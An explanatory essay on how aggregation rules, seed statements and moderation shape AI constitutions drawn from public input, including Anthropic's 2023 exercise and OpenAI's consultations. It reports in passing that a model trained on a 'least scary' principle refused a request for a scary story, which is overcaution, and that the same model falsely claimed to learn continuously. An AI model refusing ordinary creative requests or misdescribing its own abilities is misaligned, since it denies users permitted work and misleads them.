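# How the Aggregation Procedure Shapes AI Constitutions Drawn from Public Input

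## What a public constitution for AI is and why the procedure matters

An AI constitution is a written list of principles that developers use to train or steer a model. A public constitution takes its principles from statements that members of the public wrote or voted on. In the best-known case, in 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation in San Francisco, asked about a thousand Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The organisers then had to turn some 38,000 votes into a document short enough to train a model on. They decided which proposals to show, how to score agreement, how many statements to keep and how to word them. Equally defensible decisions might have produced a different constitution from the same voters.

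### How written principles train a model

Developers commonly shape a chatbot's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. There are tens of thousands of these comparisons, often kept private, and nobody can work out what values they add up to by reading them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name that replaces the human comparisons about harm with a short list of written principles.

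The method has two stages. In the first, a model answers a prompt that invites a harmful reply, criticises its answer using a random principle from the list, and rewrites it. The developers then train a model on the rewritten answers. In the second, the trained model gives two answers to the same prompt, and a separate model picks the one that better fits a random principle. The developers use many thousands of these choices to train a preference model, which can score any answer, and then use reinforcement learning to move the assistant towards answers with high scores. Bai and colleagues used 16 principles and about 183,000 comparisons, or roughly 11,000 per principle.

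Because the draw is random, every principle on the list carries the same weight. One that barely qualified counts as much in training as one that nearly everybody supported, while one that just missed qualifying has no effect. Bai and colleagues chose their own principles in what they called a "fairly ad hoc" way and thought a larger set of stakeholders should redo the work.

### The Collective Constitutional AI exercise

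Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 US adults to contribute to a public constitution for AI, with a sample meant to mirror the adult population in age, gender, income and geography (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because participants in unscreened pilots had submitted confused or off-topic statements. The team did not expect this filter to bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had by then heard of ChatGPT or used it. But people can have heard of ChatGPT without reading about generative AI or discussing it, so the sample represents a more attentive public than the demographic matching suggests.

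Participants voted on Polis, an open-source platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The convener (the organisation that runs the exercise and sets its rules) supplied 21 seed statements to start the voting, and participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add statements. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, though the paper gives an average of 34. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and proposals that could not be implemented through training, leaving 275 statements, roughly a quarter of the total.

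An algorithm sorted the voters into two opinion groups based on how similarly they had voted. The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a score that multiplies the groups' agreement rates, and went down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas. They then merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction to choose one response over another, producing a public constitution of 75 principles.

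To test the effect of the public list, the team trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own list of 58 principles, keeping everything else the same. About half the concepts in the two lists overlapped, but the public list emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The two models scored within half a percentage point of each other on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, while the model trained on the public list showed less stereotyping in all nine social categories of a standard bias test.

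Single principles may also have affected the models' behavior. The public constitution includes an instruction to choose the response that is "least scary", and when the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on it declined, while the other model told the story. Huang and colleagues wrote such prompts to bring out differences, and they had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its constitution, so the case is only an illustration. Still, a user who wants a ghost story has an interest in whether the constitution includes that statement.

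The two companies that have worked most visibly on public input still decide their models' rules themselves. Anthropic wrote the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, with comments from outside experts. This long explanatory document replaced a list of standalone principles. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a consultation in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked ready-made responses. The company compared their rankings with its rulebook, the Model Spec, and adopted some changes after internal review. OpenAI conceded that its choice of prompts had shaped the feedback and that it had not checked the final proposals with the participants.

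Researchers still use the 75 principles of 2023 as a record of American opinion. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) turns each principle into 40 test questions and ranks models by their answers, on the ground that the list expresses the norms of a representative US public. A legal study, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), treats the 2023 results as pointing towards more democratic AI alignment. Any accident of procedure that put a principle on the list, or kept one off, also affects the work that relies on it.

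### The same votes, different lists

An aggregation rule is a fixed method that turns many people's votes into one collective result. The most familiar is counting how many people vote for each option. Machine learning contains many others that nobody chose as voting rules. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that ordinary preference training can amount to a Borda count, a rule that gives each option points for its place in every voter's ranking, even when the designers meant to take no position on how to combine preferences. People running public input projects can give the choice of rule almost as little thought. According to *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), many of the teams in OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI project assumed that some method of agreeing on principles exists.

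A small invented example shows how the result depends on the aggregation rule. Ten people vote on three statements, and the constitution has room for two. The voters form two groups, one of seven and one of three, and members of each group tend to vote alike.

| Statement | Agree, group of seven | Agree, group of three | Agree, all ten | Agreement rate in the group that likes it least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
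| A | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0% |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 57% |
| C | 2 | 3 | 5 | 29% |

Ranking by total votes puts A and B in the constitution. Ranking by the last column, known as the minimum rule, selects B and C, as does multiplying the two groups' rates together, which the 2023 team did. The votes are the same in each case, and each rule has a respectable argument behind it. Ranking by total votes counts every person equally, while the minimum rule keeps a small group from having to live under a principle that all its members reject. The political scientist William Riker concluded from this kind of instability that no voting result deserves to be called the people's will.

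### Noise, settings and values

Lists can vary with procedure for different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

Sampling noise is the variation in results that comes from which people happened to be asked. If one member of the group of seven had rejected B and accepted C, the totals would have been seven, five and six, and the head count would have chosen A and C. Real exercises have more voters, but fewer per statement than the total vote counts might suggest. For example, 38,252 votes spread over 275 statements average about 139 per statement. If 85 per cent of the population supports a statement, support in a random sample of 139 people will usually fall between 79 and 91 per cent, so two statements a few points apart can easily be ranked in the wrong order. More voters, or more votes from each, would reduce this uncertainty.

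A larger sample does not remove the influence of arbitrary technical settings, such as the number of opinion groups and the length of the list. If the software had put all ten voters in the example into one group, the minimum rule would have been the same as the head count and would have selected A and B. The 2023 limit of 95 ideas came from the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that no "true" reference point existed and that they could have counted principles instead. Researchers can test whether such a setting matters by changing it and running the calculation again.

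Even with unlimited data and flawless software, a convener still has to make value choices, such as whether three people should be able to keep out a principle that the other seven all want. A convener looking for consensus will say yes. Another may want as few people as possible to end up with nothing they support, which is one of the ideas behind proportional representation. In the example, that aim selects A and C, because each of the ten voters agrees with A or C, while either of the other pairs leaves at least one person out. Any of the three possible pairs can therefore win, depending on which of three defensible aims the convener chooses.

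A similar dispute arose in the real exercise. One seed statement was that the AI should prioritize the common good over individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should prioritize personal responsibility and liberty over collective welfare. Neither had consensus across the two groups, so both were left out, and the constitution takes neither side. The votes cannot determine whether this is a fair settlement or a failure to represent people with firm views, because that depends on what a constitution is for.

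In practice, technical settings are hard to separate from value choices. Under a consensus rule, each group has something close to a veto, so asking the software for three groups instead of two also adds a near-veto. Cleaning the data can involve value choices too. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the announcement that preceded the paper, describes the team's debate over whether to delete duplicate statements. Keeping them would in some sense have "better preserved majority opinions", and the team was not sure it had made the right choice.

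### Participants' wishes or the procedure's selection

The principles in a public constitution may reflect what the participants want or what the procedure selects. This distinction would not matter if every defensible procedure returned the same principles. Where the principles change with the procedure, the convener has contributed by choosing the procedure and cannot attribute the result to the participants alone.

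The 2023 list probably contains some of each. Its voters largely agreed with one another. Huang and colleagues computed an index that runs from 0, when everyone votes the same way, to 1, when votes are evenly split between agreement and disagreement. The median statement scored 0.25, which corresponds to a split of about seven to one if nobody passes. Statements against cruelty or in favour of truthfulness would presumably make the list under any sensible rule. But widespread agreement also gives statements similar levels of support, so little separates the last statement included from the first one excluded.

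The researchers acknowledged that their scoring method, their merging of similar statements and their rewording all introduced "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning choices that an investigator could reasonably have made differently and that may alter the findings. As precautions, they used a numerical score, had two or three people do the manual work independently before settling differences by consensus, and changed the original wording as little as they could. These steps protect against one person's bias in carrying out the chosen procedure, but they don't show what another procedure would have produced. The numerical score was also a choice, and *Community by Design* (2025) calls group-aware consensus "largely ad hoc". Anthropic reports that the team also built a prototype on a rival platform, All Our Ideas, and dropped it at the last minute.

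A sensitivity analysis would help here, by repeating the procedure under other defensible choices to see how the result changes. Huang and colleagues left that to future work, but they published the anonymised votes and the code behind the constitution so others could attempt it. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026), which deals with the instructions public bodies give to language models, goes further and calls for the aggregation rule itself to be open to inspection, with a log of its inputs and outputs, so that affected groups can check whether it suppresses disagreement.

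### The steps of an exercise

A convener who runs such an exercise meets the choices in roughly this order:

1. Define the public, recruit participants, and choose what to ask them and how to combine their answers.
2. Decide which statements people vote on, by writing seed statements, moderating submissions and settling who sees what.
3. Collect the votes and sort the participants into opinion groups, if the aggregation rule needs groups.
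4. Score each statement and set the cut-off.
5. Settle whether the list should hold only common ground or should also give sizeable minorities a share of the places. This choice comes best before anyone has seen the scores.
6. Merge and reword the selected statements into principles, and train the model on them.
7. Repeat the analysis under other defensible choices and record which principles survive.
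8. Decide what to claim, in public, about the participants' wishes.

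## Choosing what to ask and how to combine the answers

A convener first chooses the form of the question, which limits what participants can express. Voting "agree" or "disagree" on a statement doesn't let people indicate how much they care about it, and those asked to rank four chatbot replies cannot propose a different one. The form also restricts the aggregation rule, which can only combine what the convener has collected, so no rule can recover strength of feeling from agree-or-disagree votes alone.

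The widest comparison of forms comes from Democratic Inputs to AI, a grant programme OpenAI announced in May 2023. The programme drew nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). A committee of OpenAI staff and outside experts in democratic governance picked ten teams, each of which received $100,000 to design and test a democratic way of setting rules for AI systems. The committee wanted a range of backgrounds and approaches, so the teams asked their participants very different things.

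### Voting on one another's answers

The Collective Dialogues team put open questions to the public and let participants vote on one another's answers. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes three runs with US participants, on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each run took about two weeks, cost around $10,000 and involved 1,500 or 1,600 people, including 1,000 recruited for the final vote.

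In the first round, 250 to 300 people read background material, exchanged views and typed answers to questions such as what an assistant should do when doctors disagree about a vaccine. They then voted on a sample of each other's answers. Nobody could read every answer, so the platform, Remesh, used machine learning to predict the votes that participants had not cast. The team scored each answer by the minimum rule, comparing demographic groups such as age groups and supporters of each party. The Polis exercise of 2023 had instead compared groups of people who voted alike.

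One table of results from the vaccine run illustrates the minimum rule. An estimated 55 per cent of 273 participants agreed that the assistant should give all available information and refer people to the CDC, the US public health agency. An estimated 55 per cent also agreed that it should avoid the topic altogether, so these incompatible answers tie on a head count. Across the age, religion and gender groups in the table, support for giving information falls as low as 46 per cent, among people under 34, while support for avoiding the topic never falls below 51 per cent. On those groups alone, the minimum rule ranks avoiding the topic above giving information. But only 82 participants were under 34, and sampling noise for a group of that size is about 11 points either way, so the five-point gap may be due to chance.

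GPT-4, a language model, then summarised the highest-scoring answers and drafted 30 to 40 policy clauses. Each clause's score was the strength with which the best-matching answer supported it, from 0 to 1, multiplied by that answer's lowest agreement rate in any group. A clause with a strength of 0.8 and a lowest rate of 0.6 scored 0.48. The organisers chose 7 to 15 clauses by hand from the ranked list and sent them to experts found through personal networks. One doctor's comment led to a new clause that ranks medical sources by trustworthiness, from the guidelines of medical societies down to doctors' opinions. The public had not proposed this clause, but 64 per cent supported it in the final vote. Before that vote, a second group of 250 to 300 people criticised the draft and the organisers revised it again.

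In the final vote, 75 per cent supported the medical policy, 78 per cent the vaccine policy and 81 per cent the policy on wars. Each policy had the support of at least 72 per cent of Democrats, independents and Republicans, which is notable for vaccines. OpenAI reports the party figure as if it applied to every guideline, but the figure is for each policy as a whole. Support for single clauses ran from 63 to 95 per cent, so a less popular clause could pass as part of a popular policy. Participants also had no alternative policies to choose from, so the large majorities show that people found these policies acceptable, but not whether they would have preferred others.

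Support also depended on when people were asked. The team asked them whether they supported a policy before and after they judged its clauses one by one, and support rose every time. A convener who reports only the later figure will therefore show more support than people expressed at first.

Konya and colleagues acknowledge that searching for consensus cannot settle an issue when none exists and a decision must still be made. They suggest a more flexible formula with two settings, which control how much extra weight the least supportive groups receive and how much a group's size counts. At one extreme, the formula gives the same result as a head count, and at the other, the same result as the minimum rule. They leave open which settings are right and say the answer may depend on the situation.

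### Comparing values

The Democratic Fine-Tuning team rejected votes on statements. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, point to statements from the 2023 Polis exercise, such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". Some of these read like policies and others like vague hopes, and two people who agree with the same sentence may have different values in mind.

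The team instead asked a representative sample of 500 Americans about their own choices. It gave them three deliberately divisive prompts, including a request for advice about abortion, and a chatbot interviewed each participant about what they pay attention to when making that kind of choice. The chatbot discarded merely practical considerations and wrote up the rest as a "values card", with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. One participant's criterion was whether the adviser can encourage the person to make their own choice without imposing another agenda. Another was whether the adviser can help the person find people with more wisdom and life experience.

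Participants then saw pairs of cards and judged which value was wiser in the given context. Here, a person considers value A wiser than B if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need B, perhaps because A captures what mattered about B or balances it against other concerns. Together, the judgments form a moral graph, a network of values in which each link represents a judgment that one value is wiser than another in a particular context.

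Asking this question can produce a different winner than counting supporters. Suppose that 70 of 100 participants describe value A in their interviews and 30 describe value B, so a head count selects A. If all 30 who described B judge it wiser, and 25 of the others come to agree after seeing the two side by side, B wins by 55 to 45. Klingefjord and colleagues want this to be possible because they believe people's values improve with experience. They think that averaging values, or looking for those that diverse groups share, would select "the fat middle of wisdom". In their trial, values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest without anyone naming experts in advance. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as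 the wisest.

The interview also removes participants' positions on specific issues. A participant who begins with "Abortion is Murder" is asked about meaningful choices in their own life, which produces a more personal value that opponents find easier to respect. The team counts this as protection against slogans, but a participant may sincerely want the assistant to refuse to help with an abortion, and no card lets them vote for that. Many such people were presumably among the 89 per cent who called the graph fair, which counts in the method's favour. However, they could judge only the process and its output, because the team left training a model on the graph to future work.

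### Tokens, sets of positions and cases

Three other teams in the programme changed the form of the question in ways that a convener could combine with an ordinary vote.

Inclusive.AI gave people voting tokens to distribute across many statements, to show how strongly they felt. Suppose ten people have ten tokens each to divide between two incompatible statements, X and Y. Seven people mildly prefer X and give it six tokens each, with four for Y, while three people care deeply about Y and give it all ten. X has seven supporters to Y's three, but Y wins on tokens by 58 to 42. A minority with strong preferences can therefore win a vote it would lose on a head count. But the method also rewards exaggeration. If the seven put all their tokens on X, X wins by 70 to 30, although nobody's opinion has changed. OpenAI reports that the team compared several voting methods, and that participants saw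 methods that register strength of feeling and give everyone an equal say as more democratic and fair. A method that people see as fair may still be easy to manipulate, so a convener should test both how fair it seems and how easily it can be manipulated.

Generative Social Choice looked for a small set of positions that together represent the range of opinion, using mathematical theory to guide how it balanced diversity and common ground. The resulting positions may contradict each other. This suits a convener who wants to understand public opinion, but one who needs a single constitution still has to decide what the model should do where the positions conflict.

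The Case Law team held workshops where experts judged specific scenarios, and recorded their opinions as a set of dimensions and considerations for each case. Cases avoid the vagueness of a principle such as "be helpful", because participants can see what they are approving. But a person or model must then decide which case a new situation resembles, and so gains much of the power to decide what a written principle would have settled in advance. Klingefjord and colleagues object that the organisers must also specify beforehand who counts as an expert.

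### What the teams learned about participants

Many of the teams found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day. OpenAI concluded that a process should either elicit more fundamental values, which change slowly, or run often enough to catch real shifts. The company published no figures on the size of these changes, and if a team asked different people on different days, sampling noise would account for some of them. Participants in the Collective Dialogues seem to have expected change. One of their most popular clauses, with average support of 85 per cent across the three runs, called for regular updates to the policy.

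Some teams also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than the general public, and that optimists were more supportive of AI models' behaviour in general. Most teams had difficulty reaching people who are not online. The choice between typing and speaking also affected who could take part. In the Philippines, a team from the news organisation Rappler found that speech recognition tools worked poorly with Tagalog and other local languages, which made the focus groups hard to transcribe.

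The clearest conflict over the aggregation rule came from the Collective Dialogues. Every session included a small group who strongly objected to stopping an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. Majority voting produced results that these people firmly opposed.

The minimum rule would probably not have helped opponents of restrictions, because the team applied it to demographic groups. If one person in ten holds such a view and these people are spread evenly over all ages, religions and parties, they lower every group's agreement rate by about ten points but never form the least favourable group. The rule protects only minorities that match the convener's categories. A question about strength of feeling would have helped these opponents more than a different way of scoring plain votes.

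### Asking about outcomes instead of rules

People may disagree about a rule because they want different things or because they expect the rule to have different effects. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, tried to separate these two sources of disagreement. They asked the public only which outcomes a chatbot should bring about or avoid and which values it should respect in the process. Experts then wrote rules they expected to achieve those objectives.

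The team divided the subject, mental health, into general information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. About 300 Americans submitted more than 1,000 statements in a first dialogue. Only about ten people voted on each statement, and a model predicted the remaining votes before the team applied the minimum rule, so the group scores were based mostly on predictions. GPT-4 turned statements that scored above roughly 50 per cent into draft objectives, and seven mental health experts revised them. About 300 people then voted on the revised list. The team kept an objective if more than 75 per cent supported it overall and more than 66 per cent did so in the least favourable group. The researchers call these thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

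Each area had five to seven each of good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. Public support for each full set was 96 to 98 per cent, with a margin of error of two points. The 2023 team had developed an earlier policy on mental health by asking directly about the model's behaviour, and that policy reached 76 per cent support. Because the topic and general method were the same, comparing these results is the closest these projects come to testing the effect of the question's form. Konya and colleagues suspect that agreement rose because participants no longer had to predict what a rule would do.

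A simpler explanation is that few people would vote against objectives such as that the user should avoid impulsive actions or come to understand the issue better. People start to disagree over what the chatbot should do to achieve them. For the objective on impulsive actions, one rule that experts judged suitable is that the chatbot should not give unsolicited advice on personal decisions. Some members of the public might prefer a chatbot that urges a person in danger to leave a partner, but the public never voted on the rules.

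The experts agreed less about the rules than the public did about the objectives. For each rule and objective, the team subtracted the share of experts who thought the rule would hurt from the share who thought it would help. The average was 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. A rule would score 0.35 if, for example, half the experts expected it to help, 15 per cent expected harm and the rest expected no effect. The near-unanimous figure therefore describes only the public's agreement on the objectives and should not be quoted as a measure of the model's behaviour.

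The sample had the same optimistic slant that other teams had noticed. Some 29 per cent were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 10 per cent in a national survey, and 19 per cent were more concerned than excited, compared with 52 per cent. The slant probably had little effect on the headline result, because every set of objectives had at least 92 per cent support in every group the researchers examined, including groups defined by excitement about AI. On a more divisive question, a 33-point gap in the share of concerned people could easily decide which statements pass.

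### Ranking and rating a model's replies

In its 2025 consultation on the Model Spec, OpenAI asked each participant to review between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, not to read the Model Spec itself. Participants ranked four replies to each prompt, explained their ranking, and rated a list of criteria for a good reply.

To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the document. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, and OpenAI warned that another model might read it differently and that earlier training on human preferences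 had probably influenced this one. Such training could make the Spec look closer to public opinion than its text is.

Rankings don't contain rules, so the company tried two methods of inferring rules from them. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the text and kept those that brought the model's ranking closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed in one conversation that people would want the assistant to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The automated method had missed this, though it can handle far more data.

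OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the announcement, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content", and the new text clarifies that this covers any content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns. OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals that had considerable support, as LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI cited the danger of targeting individuals on a large scale. Many also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had done more work on safeguards.

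OpenAI defended its caution by saying that participants had judged single replies and had not weighed wider effects such as mass political persuasion. This objection to the evidence is reasonable, but the gap results from OpenAI's own question, which never asked participants to weigh those effects. A convener who expects to reject answers for ignoring some consideration should first ask participants to consider it.

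The ratings from the same study became the basis of a public dataset in January 2026, described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). Participants had rated six criteria per prompt from −10 (a reply should avoid this) to 10 (a reply should do this). They could also add their own criteria, but nobody else rated these. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

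The researchers gave each criterion a weight equal to its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. The fourth root grows slowly, so sixteen people with an average rating of 5 produce a weight of 10, the same as one person who gives a criterion of their own the maximum rating. Averaging can also erase the strength of feeling that ratings record when people disagree sharply. If eight people rate a criterion at 10 and eight at −10, its weight is zero, as it would be if all sixteen were indifferent.

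A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four highly rated criteria per prompt and leaves out any that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted the relevant Islamic context. The shorter version includes neither criterion. The public constitution of 2023 similarly omitted both the common good and individual liberty.

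Hitzig and colleagues tested both versions on 982 people, who ranked new replies to 140 of the prompts. When two replies had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores ordered about 75 per cent of pairs the same way as the average ranking of all participants. Averaging reduces the effect of individual disagreement, so scores can match the group's ranking fairly well and still predict any one person's preferences poorly.

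### What companies do with the results

When the grant programme ended, OpenAI set up a Collective Alignment team to build a system that would collect public input on model behaviour and encode it in the company's models. More than two years later, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public feedback as one influence among several, alongside problems that staff find in testing, changes in company policy, and new products and capabilities. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final text. The company credits many past changes to public feedback, which includes ordinary feedback forms and published criticism as well as organised consultations.

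The Model Spec also ranks its rules by authority. Users and developers can override defaults, such as those on tone, but not hard rules. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI expected to adopt fewer public proposals for rules with more authority. The public therefore has more influence over rules that individual users could often change anyway than over rules that bind everyone.

Anthropic also has the final say over its constitution, so for now a convener who works with an AI company should treat the company's internal review as the last step of aggregation, one that can undo any earlier result. Unlike the earlier steps, this review has no published formula, so the convener should at least ask the company to record each proposal it rejects and why, as OpenAI did for some proposals in 2025.

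### Why the projects do not show the effect of the rule

The projects differed in topic, sample and aggregation rule at once, so comparing their headline figures cannot show that one method finds more agreement than another.

| Exercise | Topic | Participants | What participants judged | How the organisers combined the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | General rules for a chatbot | 1,002 US adults | Short statements | Product of agreement rates in two opinion groups |
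| Collective Dialogues | Medical advice, vaccines, wars | 1,500 to 1,600 Americans per topic | One another's answers, then a draft policy | Minimum rule over demographic groups, then selection by organisers and revision by experts |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | Three divisive prompts | 500 Americans | Which of two values is wiser | Moral graph |
| Chain of Alignment | Mental health | About 600 Americans | Outcomes and values | Minimum rule, revision by experts, then two thresholds |
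| OpenAI's 2025 consultation | Sensitive prompts related to the Model Spec | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Four ready-made replies | Inference by researchers and models, then internal review |

The headline percentages also measure different things, so a higher number does not indicate a better method. The 72 per cent from the Collective Dialogues is support for a policy among the party group that favoured it least. The 89 per cent from Democratic Fine-Tuning is the share of people who found a process fair, the 96 per cent from Chain of Alignment is support for a set of goals, and OpenAI's 80 per cent is agreement with a model's ranking.

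To measure the effect of the question's form, a convener would have to assign participants at random to different forms on the same topic. Measuring the effect of the aggregation rule is much cheaper, because the convener can apply several rules to the same answers without recruiting new participants. The two versions of CoVal come close to this second kind of test. They start from the same ratings, but one uses about 15 criteria per prompt and the other no more than four. They still put about 90 per cent of the tested pairs of replies in the same order. This suggests that the length of the list has little effect, but because both versions rely on average ratings, it does not show what a rule that protects minorities would have done with the same data.

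## Deciding which statements people vote on

An aggregation rule can select only from statements that people have voted on. On Polis, what they vote on depends on whom the convener admits, which seed statements open the voting, which submissions the moderators accept, and how the software picks the next statement for each person, a process known as routing. Routing matters because hardly anyone in a large exercise votes on everything. The average participant in Collective Constitutional AI voted on only about one in seven of the 275 statements that passed moderation. (The lower average of 34 votes that Huang and colleagues print comes from dividing the total by the number of submitted statements instead of participants.)

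### Screening participants

People whom the convener screens out can neither vote nor propose statements. The convener can partly make up for their missing votes by giving more weight to similar people who did take part, but weighting cannot supply the statements they would have written.

The 2023 team tested familiarity with generative AI with two multiple-choice questions, one about conversations in the past month and one about news in the past four months. It invited only people who chose generative AI both times. In its pilots, the team had tried other ways of explaining the subject and still had trouble with the data. But the filter excluded people who encounter AI without following it, such as patients whose clinic uses a chatbot, and they may want different rules from people who read about the technology. For communities with little experience of AI, Huang and colleagues recommend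 more teaching about what the systems can do and more time for deliberation, which would let people who don't follow AI take part.

The team also could not balance its sample by race because it relied on the recruitment company's demographic tools. Huang and colleagues say in their announcement that they had considered recruiting through social media advertisements or groups such as Black in AI. Either route would have brought in different participants, who would probably have submitted different statements.

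### Seed statements

Seed statements give the first participants something to vote on and set the tone of the conversation, according to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023). They also show people what a usable statement looks like. When the 2023 team ran pilots without seeds, participants were often confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise.

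Seven of the 21 seeds in the main exercise drew on Anthropic's own constitution. The team labelled each seed according to whether it encouraged or discouraged a behaviour, concerned rights, applied specifically to language models, touched on threats to humanity's survival, or might be controversial, and aimed for a fairly even spread. Twenty-one seeds is typical, as *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) found a median of 23 across 119 Polis conversations run by governments, political movements and other conveners.

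The seeds were about 8 per cent of the pool but drew about 21 per cent of the votes, according to the counts that Huang and colleagues released, so the average participant voted on about eight of them. The median seed received 272 votes, roughly twice the average for all statements. These counts contradict the team's reasoning that the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference because, with 275 statements in the pool, only the first few voters would have been more likely to see them. Participants had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, so most of those who added one had probably seen several seeds by then.

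Extra votes do not raise a statement's agreement rate, however, so heavy exposure alone would not put a seed on the final list.

### Tracing the seeds into the constitution

The appendices to the 2023 paper contain the seeds, the statements that the team merged, and the 75 final principles. Comparing them shows that at least nine of the 21 seeds led to a principle in the public constitution. Five of those nine are among the seven seeds that Anthropic's constitution inspired.

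| Seed: the AI should... | Inspired by Anthropic's constitution | Number of the final principle | Origin of the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| be as helpful to the user as possible | No | 31 | Seed and one similar statement |
| not say racist or sexist things | No | 60 | Seed and two similar statements |
| not be threatening or aggressive | Yes | 20 | Seed alone |
| not cause harm to the user or anyone else | No | 57 | Seed and one similar statement |
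| act in line with universal human equality | Yes | 65 | Seed and one similar statement |
| respect rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment | Yes | 40 | Seed alone |
| not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty | Yes | 25 | Seed alone |
| not act in a way that might threaten humanity | Yes | 24 | Seed and one similar statement |
| not give information unless very confident of it | No | 68 | Seed alone |

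Nine principles are 12 per cent of the list, but the seeds' influence could be larger, because a seed may prompt a participant to write something similar. For example, the seed about balancing both sides of controversial political issues did not qualify, but a participant's statement about reflecting both sides of the political spectrum became part of principle 23, on balanced information. Nobody can tell from the record whether the seed gave that participant the idea.

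The seeds did not have an unusually high success rate. Forty-three per cent of them qualified, compared with fewer than half of all statements, whose median group-aware consensus score of 0.70 was below the cut-off of about 0.723. None of the eight seeds labelled as potentially controversial made the list. Five of the seven Anthropic-inspired seeds qualified, against four of the other 14, but with so few seeds this difference could well be due to chance.

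The public might also have produced the same nine principles without any seeds. For five of them, the team merged the seed with similar statements from the vote, which suggests that the idea had other sources. The other four rest on a seed alone, but participants may have thought of them too. Moderators deleted duplicates, so they would have removed any proposal that repeated a seed.

The tracing does make the large overlap between the public constitution and Anthropic's list weaker evidence that ordinary Americans and the company's staff reached similar conclusions separately. In their announcement, Huang and colleagues illustrate the similarity with the principle about rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment. Participants strongly endorsed that principle, but they did not arrive at it independently, because it was a seed inspired by Anthropic's constitution.

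To measure how much seeds matter, a convener could assign participants at random to two conversations that open with different seeds, then compare the resulting lists.

### Moderation

In 2023, moderation removed far more statements than any later step did. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated alone, using criteria it had chosen in advance with Anthropic, including technical feasibility. Where possible, the moderators rewrote a statement instead of deleting it. For instance, "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users".

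The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, advises conveners in *Moderation* that removing gibberish saves everyone's time. But in 2023 the moderators also deleted some opinions. They excluded a proposal that people with criminal records should not have access to AI. They also excluded a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of reporting anything. Whether an assistant should report its user is a question of values, and it becomes a practical question when a model can send emails. The convener could have recorded the proposal and put it to a vote even if it could not be used in training.

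The moderators also applied the feasibility test inconsistently. They removed a demand that the AI keep up with current events, but the final list includes an instruction to prefer the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement", although the chatbot could not learn from its conversations. When the researchers asked their two trained models whether they could learn new things, the one trained on the public constitution said that it learned continuously, and the one trained on Anthropic's list correctly said that it did not. Huang and colleagues link the first answer to this principle, which seems to have rewarded the model for falsely claiming to learn.

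Moderators do not generally appear to use their power to remove unpopular views. Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements with others from the same conversations that had received as many votes. Agreement with the rejected statements was 9.3 percentage points lower, mostly because more people had passed on them, not because more had disagreed. This is consistent with moderators removing unclear or irrelevant material. However, the comparison covers only statements that received at least ten votes before their removal. About half the conversations used strict moderation, in which nobody sees a statement until the moderator approves it, so moderators there could reject unwelcome statements before anyone voted on them.

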